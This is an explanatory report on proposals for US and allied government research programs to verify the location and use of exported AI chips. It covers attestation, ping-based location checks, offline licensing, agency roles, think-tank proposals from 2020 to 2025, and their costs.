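# Proposals for US and Allied Government Research Programs on AI Chip Verification

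## What chip verification is and how a government research program is set up

AI chip verification means checking where an AI chip is, who holds it, or what the holder is using it for after it has been sold. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials rely largely on documents and occasional visits to check whether an exported chip is still in the country named on its paperwork. Since about 2020, think tanks, academic researchers and legislators have proposed that the US government and its allies fund research into chips whose location or use an outsider can check remotely, even when the owner wants to hide it.

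### Why governments want to check chips after sale

US export controls still apply after a chip is sold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite the principle that "the law follows the goods," so a foreign reseller who passes a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer breaks US rules. That reseller can face civil penalties from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, or a criminal case from the Justice Department. But after the sale, no one can see what happens to the chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, who supply a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, though they must ask questions if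 there are warning signs.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who has a chip after it is exported. A smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose the company and add it to the Entity List, the BIS list of restricted organizations. Because officials cannot tell harmless users from dangerous ones after export, they apply the controls to everybody. CNAS argued that better checks would let them apply fewer controls.

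Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China despite export controls. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported an estimate from the same think tank that about 100,000 controlled GPUs reached China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million.

Criminal cases give firmer evidence of how chips are smuggled, though not of how many. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the men filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy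 auditors, and that one of them and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the fakes before a Commerce Department inspection. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The claims in both cases are allegations.

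An inspector who relies on stickers can mistake a replica for a real server. Only the real chip can produce its digital signature, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a sticker check by powering up a chip and testing its cryptographic identity.

### The main hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) that supports such checks or enforces limits on use. Some authors prefer the phrase "on-chip governance" and call a chip "governable" when its mechanisms are secure enough to rely on. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, despite the name, some of these features need only a software update that puts existing security circuits to a new use. A good precedent is the security module in Apple's phones,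 which blocks unauthorized operating systems and helps deter theft. A bad one is the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s, which contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Critics of chip verification still bring it up.

Nearly everything else in chip verification depends on **attestation**, in which a chip signs statements about itself. The chip holds a secret number, the private key, and the manufacturer or verifier keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign a statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm which private key made the signature but cannot forge one. The statement might give the chip's identity, the firmware it is running or the amount of work it has done. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that went on sale in 2022, already has keys fused into it at manufacture and can issue signed reports, according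 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms.

**Location verification** combines attestation with a measurement of response time. A signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply took limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari rates the software version as near-term engineering, but how well it works in practice is disputed.

**Limits on use** are harder to enforce because the mechanism has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. One design, offline licensing, has three parts: a meter that counts work, such as clock cycles; a digital license that permits a set amount of it; and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. The issuer signs each license so that owners cannot write their own. Each license also contains one chip's identity number, so that owners cannot share it among chips,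 and a counter that only goes up, so that they cannot reuse old licenses.

Another design limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A manufacturer could therefore allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips, or set a cap on group size that a regulator can adjust. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises a few chips can use them as a bridge between groups that are supposed to be separate. Methods of training across distant sites also weaken this design because they make fast connections less important.

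**Reporting of workloads** covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. A chip could sign a count of the operations it has performed. Software could distinguish AI training from other computing by its patterns of power use and network traffic. A chip could also help prove a specific claim about a training run, such as that the developer left out a forbidden dataset, without revealing the model or the data. Ansari treats workload classification as deployable today where the cloud operator cooperates, citing classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested those classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Signed proof of what an unwilling owner has trained is among the hardest tasks, along with off-switches that a determined owner cannot remove.

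### How a ping limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip because data-center walls block the signals and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake them. Brass and Aarne made this argument in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and recommended timing network messages instead.

1. An operator sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place.
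2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

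The conversion needs one formula:

d ≤ v · t / 2

Here d is the distance from landmark to chip, t is the round-trip time, and v is the speed of the signal, which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber (two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum). Dividing by two accounts for the message traveling out and back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 12 milliseconds. Then the chip's distance from the landmark, d, is at most 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km. The nearest point of mainland China is roughly 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. It could still be outside Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,200 km, but ruling out mainland China is often enough for catching smugglers.

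Any delay increases t and widens the circle, whether it comes from congestion, a roundabout route, the chip's own computing time, or an owner deliberately holding back the reply. Delay can't make the circle's radius smaller than the true distance, because it only adds time. An owner in Shanghai who slows the replies only makes the circle too large to show that the chip is outside China. A slow reply therefore leaves the chip's location uncertain, but doesn't prove smuggling. IAPS illustrated this with measured network times to a landmark in Osaka. A one-way time of 4.665 ms from Tokyo gives a limit of 933 km, which excludes China, while 24.24 ms from Shanghai gives 4,848 km, which excludes very little.

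Delays on ordinary networks can be far worse than that. The paper records an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. For a 356 ms round trip, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km. No two points on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so the check cannot rule out any location.

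The operator can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, which includes the least added delay. An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 tries per landmark. The operator can also put landmarks close to the data centers in question. How close they need to be depends on the distance to the nearest country where the chips are forbidden. Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul needs a reply in under 6 ms to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk needs a reply in under 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks would cover the world for anti-smuggling purposes.

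Speeding a message up is the more worrying trick. An owner can avoid congestion and detours by leasing dark fiber, which is private cable with no other traffic on it. This brings the reply time closer to the minimum that the formula assumes, but not below it. Dark fiber can still fool systems that draw a tighter circle by assuming typical internet delays. A radio or laser link can bring the reply time below the formula's minimum, because signals in air or space travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious operator can use that speed for v. In the Singapore example, the limit then grows to 1,800 km, which still excludes China. This stricter test causes more false alarms. Based on some trials with real network data, IAPS guessed that chips located where their owners say they are might fail it more than half the time.

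The method locates whichever device holds the key. If an owner extracts the private key from a chip and loads it into another machine in Singapore, that machine will answer on time while the original chip works in Shenzhen, and the landmark will locate the wrong machine. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat an unreadable key as a condition of the method. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small, so removing it would take highly specialized tools. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognizing each chip by physical quirks of its hardware, because someone with physical access might extract the key.

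How secure the key must be depends on who is trying to extract it. The literature often distinguishes three kinds of opponent: firms that spend little on cheating and fear getting caught, firms that will spend a good deal but still want to avoid getting caught, and states that spend heavily and do not mind getting caught. An intelligence service may be able to extract a key that a trading company cannot, and much of the research that advocates want governments to fund aims to make keys secure against states as well.

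Pinging chips leaves gaps even if their keys are perfectly secure. A chip in a crate cannot answer a ping, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method cannot track chips between export and installation. It also does not detect a Chinese company renting time on a chip that is lawfully in Malaysia.

### How a US research program comes about

From here on, "research program" means a funded government effort to produce working technology, with a named agency, technical goals and a timetable. Governments can set one up in several ways.

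The quietest way to set up a government research program is for the head of an agency to start it. Congress gives research agencies money in fairly broad categories, and a director can usually open a new program within them without a new law. A president can also order one through an executive order or a memorandum to an agency. The order can set goals and deadlines, but it cannot provide new money. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved, so the agency has to use its existing budget or ask Congress for more.

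Congress can set up a program itself, normally in two steps. An authorization is a law that establishes or permits an activity, often with a sum attached. An appropriation is a law that supplies the money. An authorization of $50 million provides no money without an appropriation, and appropriations commonly fall short of the authorized amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, supplied about $52.7 billion for semiconductors outright, but it only authorized most of the large sums it named for science agencies, and later appropriations were smaller. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill to which legislators often attach other measures, also only authorizes spending, and the money comes from a separate defense appropriations act.

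Three agencies come up again and again in proposals on chip verification, and their jobs differ.

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, runs temporary programs and has no laboratories of its own. A program manager, hired for a few years, picks a technical problem, wins the director's approval, pays competing teams at companies and universities to work on it, and drops the approaches that fail. One DARPA program in a neighboring field is *AISS*, short for Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon. Its goal is an automated design process that builds security into a chip from the start and lets designers weigh protection against cost. It covers four threats: leaks through side channels such as power use, reverse engineering, tampering in the supply chain, and malicious circuits. A DARPA program on chip verification would need an equally specific goal.

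NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department. It has laboratories and specializes in measurement, which involves deciding what a claim such as "tamper-resistant" should mean and how to test it. Its standard for cryptographic modules already grades devices by how well they protect their keys, including against physical attack. NIST regulates almost no one, and its influence comes from the agencies and companies that adopt its standards.

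BIS, also in Commerce, is the regulator that writes export rules, grants or refuses licenses, conducts inspections and imposes penalties. It could make a verification feature a condition of export, which neither DARPA nor NIST can do, but it has no tradition of running laboratories or research contests. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough.

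A new security feature could plausibly need all three agencies, with DARPA paying for a prototype, NIST defining a test for it, and BIS writing the rule that rewards or requires it. No law requires them to act in that order or together.

### Research programs, study mandates and product mandates

Much of the confusion about what the US government has done on chip verification comes from treating three kinds of action as one. The examples below are invented.

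- **Research program.** DARPA receives $80 million over four years to fund five teams, each of which must build a casing that protects an AI chip's private key. Professional attackers get three months with every prototype, and a team whose key leaks at the halfway point loses its funding.
- **Study mandate.** This is a legal order to an agency to assess a question and report, usually without research money. Congress tells the Secretary of Commerce to report within a year on whether location checks would work for chips sold in Southeast Asia. Existing staff interview companies, read the literature and write the report. Nobody builds anything.
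- **Product mandate.** This is a legal rule that chips must have a given feature or safeguard before export. From next July, no one may export an AI chip above a certain performance level unless it can answer a weekly location check. The manufacturers do the engineering and bear the cost.

Any of these can exist without the others. A product mandate may push companies to do their own research, but only on ways to satisfy the rule, and they need not publish what they learn. A study may recommend a research program that Congress never funds. One bill can also combine several kinds of action, so its title doesn't reliably show what it contains. The Chip Security Act, the best-known bill in this field, is mainly a product mandate. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require location verification on exported AI chips.

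## What think tanks and researchers asked agencies to do, 2020 to mid-2025

In *A National Secure Electronics Initiative*, Eric Breckenfeld (2020), a consultant to DARPA and other defense clients, urged the next administration to start a national research effort on the security of computer hardware. The memo was published two years before the United States restricted exports of AI chips, through the Day One Project, a series of policy ideas from the Federation of American Scientists. It focused on sabotage and theft by foreign factories, which might copy a design, sell extra chips on the side, or insert a "hardware trojan," a hidden circuit that leaks data or disables a weapon. The memo mentions AI only in a list of technologies that run on chips.

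The Defense Department already funded research on these threats, but Breckenfeld thought it too narrow. It served military systems, whose buyers can absorb costs that a hospital or a city water company can't, and it favored near-term fixes over basic research. There was also no agreed measure of hardware security. Users of AES, an encryption cipher that NIST adopted as a standard, can state its strength in numbers. Breckenfeld wanted similar metrics for hardware, covering how likely an attack is to succeed, how much harm would follow, and how likely it is to go unnoticed until the harm is done. An executive order would launch the effort, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would coordinate it. Defense, Energy, the National Science Foundation and NIST would share new research budgets of at least $5 billion. Program managers would pick promising laboratory work,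 have "red teams" attack it, and scale up whatever survived.

Later authors kept the executive order, the role for NIST and the hired attackers, and applied them to AI chips.

### The export regulator asks for ideas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which also included seven questions for the public. In the second, BIS asked for technical features that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of exported chips to train the most capable AI models. BIS could then exempt chips with those features from the controls.

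Officials gave the example of a manufacturer that could sell a product containing up to 256 AI chips with fast connections among them, but limit communication between that group and the outside world to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would sign its messages to show the others that it belonged to the group, and would keep its private key in a tamperproof part of the chip. The cap therefore needs the same unreadable key as location verification.

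A 1 GB/s cap would greatly slow large training runs, because chips training one model together must repeatedly pool the corrections each has computed. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 2,000 GB, which takes 33 minutes at 1 GB/s. A run with 100,000 exchanges would spend more than six years on communication alone. Links inside the group of 256 chips would stay fast, so a university could train small and medium models as before. Developers could get around the cap by exchanging less often. If a training method pools corrections once every 500 steps, the same run needs 200 exchanges, which take under five days. BIS wanted designs that "would be difficult to circumvent," but this method requires no change to the hardware.

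The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked how long such designs would take to reach the market, what they would cost, and whether anyone would buy the chips. It offered the prospect of an exemption but no research money. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, answered in January 2024 with a report that repeated BIS's question in its subtitle and worked out two designs, offline licensing and a cap on the number of connected chips. CNAS credits that report with coining the term "hardware-enabled mechanism."

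### *Secure, Governable Chips*

The most detailed program of the period was CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote in a joint project with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It came out the same month as RAND's report. The paper argued that export controls broad enough to work reduce American firms' sales, annoy partner countries and encourage foreign companies to design products without American parts. It also argued that export controls are hard to enforce, as the smuggling cases suggest.

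CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip was running genuine, current firmware and, where the rules required one, that it held a valid operating license. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. If someone discovered a firmware flaw after export, the owner would therefore have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip, so the government would not depend on the owner's goodwill to repair its safeguards.

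Leading chips already had many of the necessary parts but lacked protection against a well-funded owner with a laboratory. CNAS guessed that leading firms could add this protection in 18 months to four years. Partial versions could go into use sooner. A firmware update could add a simple license to chips already bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The next generation of chips could be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves permanent marks, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Full tamper-proofing would come last and make most visits unnecessary.

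CNAS wanted the president to issue an executive order creating an interagency working group under NIST. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies would lend staff, and a panel from industry and universities would advise on research and standards. The group would work to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-center AI chips. CNAS chose an executive order to force a quick start on work that needed years of cooperation between government and industry. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and a working group founded in 2024 might have lasted only a year.

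The working group aimed to change commercial products, but NIST cannot compel companies to do so. CNAS expected chip companies to do the large majority of the engineering, because only they can alter their own designs. It proposed a smaller research role for NIST, finding and funding work that outsiders could do and companies could adopt later. Its example was a tamper-proof enclosure, a housing that nobody can open to alter the chip without ruining it. University and commercial security laboratories could develop one without seeing Nvidia's designs. DARPA program managers and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium that funds academic work, would help choose and pay for projects. NIST would also publish technical standards, with working examples for companies to copy.

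CNAS proposed that the Department of Homeland Security handle testing through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA would run red-team exercises and pay outsiders for flaws they found, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of AI chips already on sale. As the features proved reliable, the Commerce Department would relax export licenses one destination at a time, so a chip might qualify for one country before a riskier one. CNAS also wanted the State and Commerce Departments to bring in allies, and advised chip firms to start early to be ready when the rules changed.

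### How an export promise would change a chipmaker's incentives

Chip companies still needed a reason to do the engineering, so CNAS borrowed an idea from vaccine policy. In an ordinary **advance market commitment**, before a product exists, a government promises to buy it if it meets a set standard. Governments and a foundation used one in 2009 to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. A drug company may otherwise fear that once it has paid for research and a factory, buyers will bargain the price down to the cost of production, and a binding promise removes that fear.

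Under the "advance export market commitments" in the CNAS report, the Commerce Department would publish a list of security features and promise that chips with those features could go to certain markets. It could promise to replace country-wide restrictions with limits on particular users and uses, or not to extend controls to new countries. It could also drop the "presumption of denial," under which officials refuse a license unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS noted that export controls cost chip firms a great deal of revenue, so access to markets could pay for the research without government purchases or other public money.

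The effect on a company is easy to write down. A firm that looks only at profit will develop the feature if

p · (a₁ − a₀) · M > C

Here C is the development cost and p is the chance that the engineering works. M is the profit from the market at stake, a₁ is the chance of being allowed to sell there with the feature, and a₀ is the chance without it.

In a hypothetical example, developing a chip security feature costs a firm $200 million and has a 60% chance of success. The market at stake is worth $1 billion in profit, and the firm thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping that market if it does nothing. Officials have spoken favorably of secure chips, so the firm estimates that the feature would raise that chance to 70%. The expected gain is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) × $1 billion, or $120 million, which is less than the development cost, so the firm does not invest. If a definite promise from the Commerce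 Department raises the 70% to 100%, the expected gain becomes $300 million, which exceeds the cost.

The idea can fail if the firm doubts that the promise will last. In the same calculation, if the firm sees a 40% chance that a later administration will drop the promise and return it to even odds, a₁ falls to 80%, the gain is $180 million, and the firm stays out. A vaccine company can sue a government that breaks a signed contract, but a chipmaker relying on export policy has much less protection because BIS can rewrite its rules whenever officials see a new threat.

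The promise is also worth less if the firm expects to sell anyway. If lobbying or a trade deal raises a₀ to 90%, even a perfectly reliable promise is worth only $60 million. Export access is a reward only while the threat of losing it is believable, so a government that relaxes controls for other reasons removes the incentive.

The government would do this "without spending public money," but it would take on a security risk, because it would allow chips into destinations it would otherwise have blocked and could not get them back if the feature failed. The Commerce Department must also describe the feature precisely before anyone has built it, which is manageable for a signed reply to a location ping but very hard for a casing that must resist an intelligence service for years. The vaccine precedent is encouraging mainly for the easier kind of task, since pneumococcal vaccines were already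 in late development when the 2009 commitment began.

### The replies to BIS and the Senate roadmap

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, answered BIS's request. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, asked the agency to consider requiring secure enclaves on advanced chips. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. They thought enclaves could store keys and check the machine's software more robustly than the trusted platform modules already on relevant chips. They also asked BIS to support chipmakers and outside experts in auditing, testing and improving chip security.

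Chaudhry and Klein offered a demonstration that FLI had built with Mithril Security, a startup. In it, the owner of an AI model lets a borrower run the model inside an enclave on the borrower's Intel processor, where the borrower can use it but cannot copy it. The owner receives reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does and keeps an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged that the prototype was too slow for real use and that some hardware attacks still had to be addressed. The demonstration showed that two companies that distrust each other can cooperate on ordinary hardware, but it did not address the harder case of a smuggler who has the chip and can physically tamper with it.

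CNAS (2024) also filed comments on the rule, pointing out that the controls target a wide range of military and surveillance uses, which need very different amounts of controlled hardware. BIS's example, a cap on connected chips, would restrain someone training a giant model but do little about a smaller system for military planning.

In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group of Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a roadmap after hearing the previous autumn from executives, academics and advocates, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and FLI's Max Tegmark. The roadmap encouraged Senate committees to investigate whether BIS needed new powers and whether it was feasible to build security mechanisms into the most powerful AI chips. That passage included no research funding. Two months later, according to CNAS, the Senate Appropriations Committee told the Commerce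 Department to report on whether on-chip mechanisms could help enforce export controls. The instruction called for only a small study and appeared in a committee report, which agencies usually respect although it is not law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), published a month after the roadmap, asked Congress for both research funding and a product mandate. It warned that leaving matters to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. Congress would fund BIS research on on-chip governance, covering proof of location and the ability to switch a chip off after a serious violation, and then provide more funds to put the results into export rules. Under the mandate, BIS would grant export licenses for high-end chips only if they carried such features, and American developers of the most advanced AI would have to use them at home as well.

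The requests for a mandate and for development money are hard to reconcile. The Future of Life Institute described today's chips as already capable of this kind of security, at no serious cost to their makers. If that is right, a mandate could come first and the development money is hard to justify. But CNAS said commercial security features are not designed to stop a well-funded owner with physical access. If CNAS was right, Congress would be requiring a feature before anyone knew how to make it withstand such an owner. BIS would also be an unusual choice to run the research because it has no laboratories. The argument for choosing it is that it would know exactly what its inspectors and licensing officers needed.

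### The December 2024 working paper

By the end of 2024 CNAS had moved toward direct public funding. The CNAS working paper on securing the AI chip supply chain, by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, kept the view that Nvidia, Intel and AMD were best placed to do most of the work. It put direct funding and public-private partnerships at the top of its recommendations, however, and named existing organizations to provide them:

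- DARPA would take the risky early research. It could extend current projects, such as one on building security into hardware and firmware, or open new ones.
- The Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department network that helps laboratory designs reach the factory, would build early prototypes.
- The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research consortium set up under the CHIPS Act, would support the prototypes until industry could adopt them. Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center, would announce a program and invite bids.
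- NIST would bring together funders and companies, and develop standards.

CNAS suggested that Natcast's program could be a "grand challenge" to build secure mechanisms of any kind, or a set of narrower contests for location verification or offline licensing. A federal program on chip packaging could work on the tamper-proof casing. None of this required a new agency, though each organization would have had to add the work to its plans. CNAS also mentioned Britain's research agency ARIA as a possible partner.

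The proposals justified government involvement as a division of labor. Companies would refine what they could sell soon, while public money would fund long shots, above all designs that might ease the conflict between security, performance and privacy. Intelligence agencies could contribute their knowledge of sophisticated attacks on hardware. CNAS added an argument unrelated to exports. AI companies want to stop spies and disloyal employees from stealing their models, and a thief with physical access to a machine poses much the same problem as a smuggler who owns it. Research on one problem helps with the other, so chipmakers have a paying customer for at least part of the work.

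CNAS's December proposal kept the market incentive but changed its form to conditional export licensing. At the time, BIS generally approved license applications for AI chips going to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates. Under the proposal, chips with secure location verification would keep this presumption of approval, and chips without it would face a presumption of denial. In the earlier formula, the January commitments mostly raise a₁, the chance of selling with the feature, while the December scheme lowers a₀, the chance of selling without it. If the odds were 90% with the feature and 10% without, the same hypothetical project would be worth $480 million to the firm. This is a much stronger incentive, and close to a product mandate for any company that wants to sell in those markets.

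The third recommendation was for NIST to collect existing security standards, work out where they fell short for AI chips in an adversary's possession, and fill the gaps, because a license condition needs a definition of "secure." One starting point was FIPS 140-3, NIST's graded standard for cryptographic modules. Others came from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that includes almost every large chip and computing firm. It runs a program for appraising the security of data-center equipment and another, Caliptra, that publishes an open design for protecting chips at the hardware level.

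They avoided backing any one mechanism, since some of their favorites might turn out useless or harmful. They also disagreed with FLI about off-switches. They listed offline licensing but said explicitly that they did not advocate a power to shut chips down remotely at will. A license could require the agreement of several parties, including both companies and governments, so that no single party could use it alone.

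### Lead times and a contract with Nvidia

In February 2025, under the new administration, OSTP and a federal coordinating office for computing research asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. CNAS sent its recommendations in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025). IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) included advice on denying advantages to adversaries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed research "moonshots" on the reliability and security of AI under one heading and better export control enforcement under another, a division also found in the wider debate. OSTP held a second consultation that spring on federal AI research priorities, and CNAS responded with *Securing America's AI Future* (2025).

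IAPS promoted location verification more directly than any other idea. When the Action Plan appeared in July, an IAPS researcher suggested that the government work with Nvidia to try the method on the company's chips in high-risk countries. Such a pilot would cost little and, unlike most of the other proposals, would test equipment already in the field.

The May 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues made the best case for starting early. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It argued that technical research "cannot be purely reactive" because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. For example, if a government decided in 2027 that it needed chips with a hardened key, and research took two years and design and manufacturing two more, the first such chips would go on sale in 2031. Customers would go on using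 older ones for years after that. If the research were finished before the decision, the first secure chips would go on sale in 2029.

One objection to starting research years ahead of a policy is that researchers may build the wrong thing. O'Gara and colleagues accepted that nobody can foresee every use of these features, or even whether governments will want them, and concluded that researchers should favor flexible tools that policymakers can adopt or decline. The case for starting early is also weaker for anything a company can deliver in a firmware update, which reaches existing chips in weeks or months. It is strongest for tamper resistance, which has to be built in when the chip is made.

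O'Gara and colleagues were also cautious about what chipmakers would get in return. Better monitoring might in principle let governments lift export controls, but the group thought officials would need extremely high confidence and would probably keep several layers of defense anyway. They thought it more realistic that secure chips would keep governments from extending controls to more countries. That would be worth something to Nvidia, but much less than renewed access to China.

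*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most forceful proposal. It describes a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. A team at an Energy Department national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty on AI. The paper suggests Sandia because it already works on remote sensing and verification. The team would be separate from the main AGI project and need less secrecy.

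To get chip expertise, the government would sign a defense contract with Nvidia and could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put that work ahead of the company's other business. Breckenfeld had cited the act in 2020 for a less coercive purpose, using its funding powers to help companies scale up finished technology. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to give the work priority because RAND had concluded that the mechanisms might take several years to develop and deploy, and Nvidia employs many of the people who could shorten that time. But a priority order works best for goods that a company already knows how to make. It can put engineers on a project without ensuring that the company contributes its best engineers or ideas, and a government with no rival supplier would find it hard to tell whether the company had done so. The proposal also depends on a scenario that has not happened.

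### Who should lead, and whether to pay for effort or for results

| Proposal | Lead or main funder | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Breckenfeld, 2020 | White House | Executive order and new research budgets |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023 | BIS | Exemption from export controls |
| CNAS, January 2024 | NIST | Executive order and export promises |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2024 | BIS | Research funds and a product mandate |
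| CNAS, December 2024 | Several existing research bodies | Research funds and conditional licenses |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | An Energy Department laboratory | Defense contract |

The proposals have more in common than the table suggests. Nearly all called for skilled attackers to test the hardware, and most called for technical standards, usually from NIST. In those on AI chips, the leading chipmakers were expected to be closely involved, and most of these proposals said verification need not expose customers' data. CNAS and FLI both argued that secure chips could allow narrower export controls, a benefit meant to appeal to companies that would otherwise see only costs.

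Think tanks and researchers disagreed about which agency should lead, partly because none has everything the job requires. NIST can test security and BIS can reward it, but neither can do both. An Energy Department laboratory has experience with treaties and secrets but little say over commercial chips. The White House can direct all of them, but only while the president stays interested. CNAS's first plan dealt with this by dividing the work under a NIST-led group. Its second plan put less emphasis on a single leader, spreading the funding across more organizations and giving the semiconductor center a coordinating role.

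The proposals disagree about whether to use what economists call push or pull funding. Push funding, such as a DARPA grant, pays for effort and accepts that some projects will fail. Pull funding, such as a purchase promise or an export exemption, rewards only success. A grant suits work that no company can profit from alone, such as developing a tamper-proof casing that Nvidia's competitors could also use. A market reward suits the last stage, when a company has to fit the feature into a product, because the company knows its own costs and officials don't. CNAS wanted both from the start, but it relied mainly on pull in January 2024 and listed push first by December.

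Pull measures also depend on push measures more than their supporters tended to admit. BIS cannot promise an exemption for "secure" chips until someone can test whether a chip is secure, and there was no accepted test of security against attacks by a state. To develop one, people must try hard to break real chips and publish enough of what they learn for NIST to write a standard. CNAS's proposed public prize for breaking AI chips already on sale came closest to a first step, and it needed neither a new chip nor a promise about exports.

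## What the proposed programs would cost and what government already funds

Few of the proposals for research on chip verification include a cost estimate. The clearest, about $30 million over three years, is from the Institute for Progress (IFP). *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* offers two ways to spend it. One is a DARPA-style program with competing teams. The other is a focused research organization, typically a nonprofit in which a single team works toward a fixed technical goal. IFP thought public money, private money or a mix could fund the second.

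### What the sums would buy

IFP wanted a $30 million prototype with four parts. A small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would check claims about what the chip is doing. An interlock would place that processor in the path of the chip's data, so the processor would not have to rely on the rest of the machine. An enclosure would detect tampering, wipe the secrets inside and disable the chip. Secure updates would let the maker repair flaws after sale.

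US agencies grade new technology on a readiness scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (proven in use). IFP aimed for 5 or 6, meaning a prototype that works in realistic conditions but is not ready for manufacture, and expected industry to take over from there. IFP did not break down the $30 million, so it is unclear how much would be left for hiring attackers to test the prototype.

Breckenfeld's 2020 proposal, at $5 billion, is far larger because it covered the security of electronics in general. It assigned $2 billion to the Defense Department, $1.25 billion each to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, and $500 million to NIST, but did not specify a spending period. Some of the Defense Department's share would have gone to existing programs.

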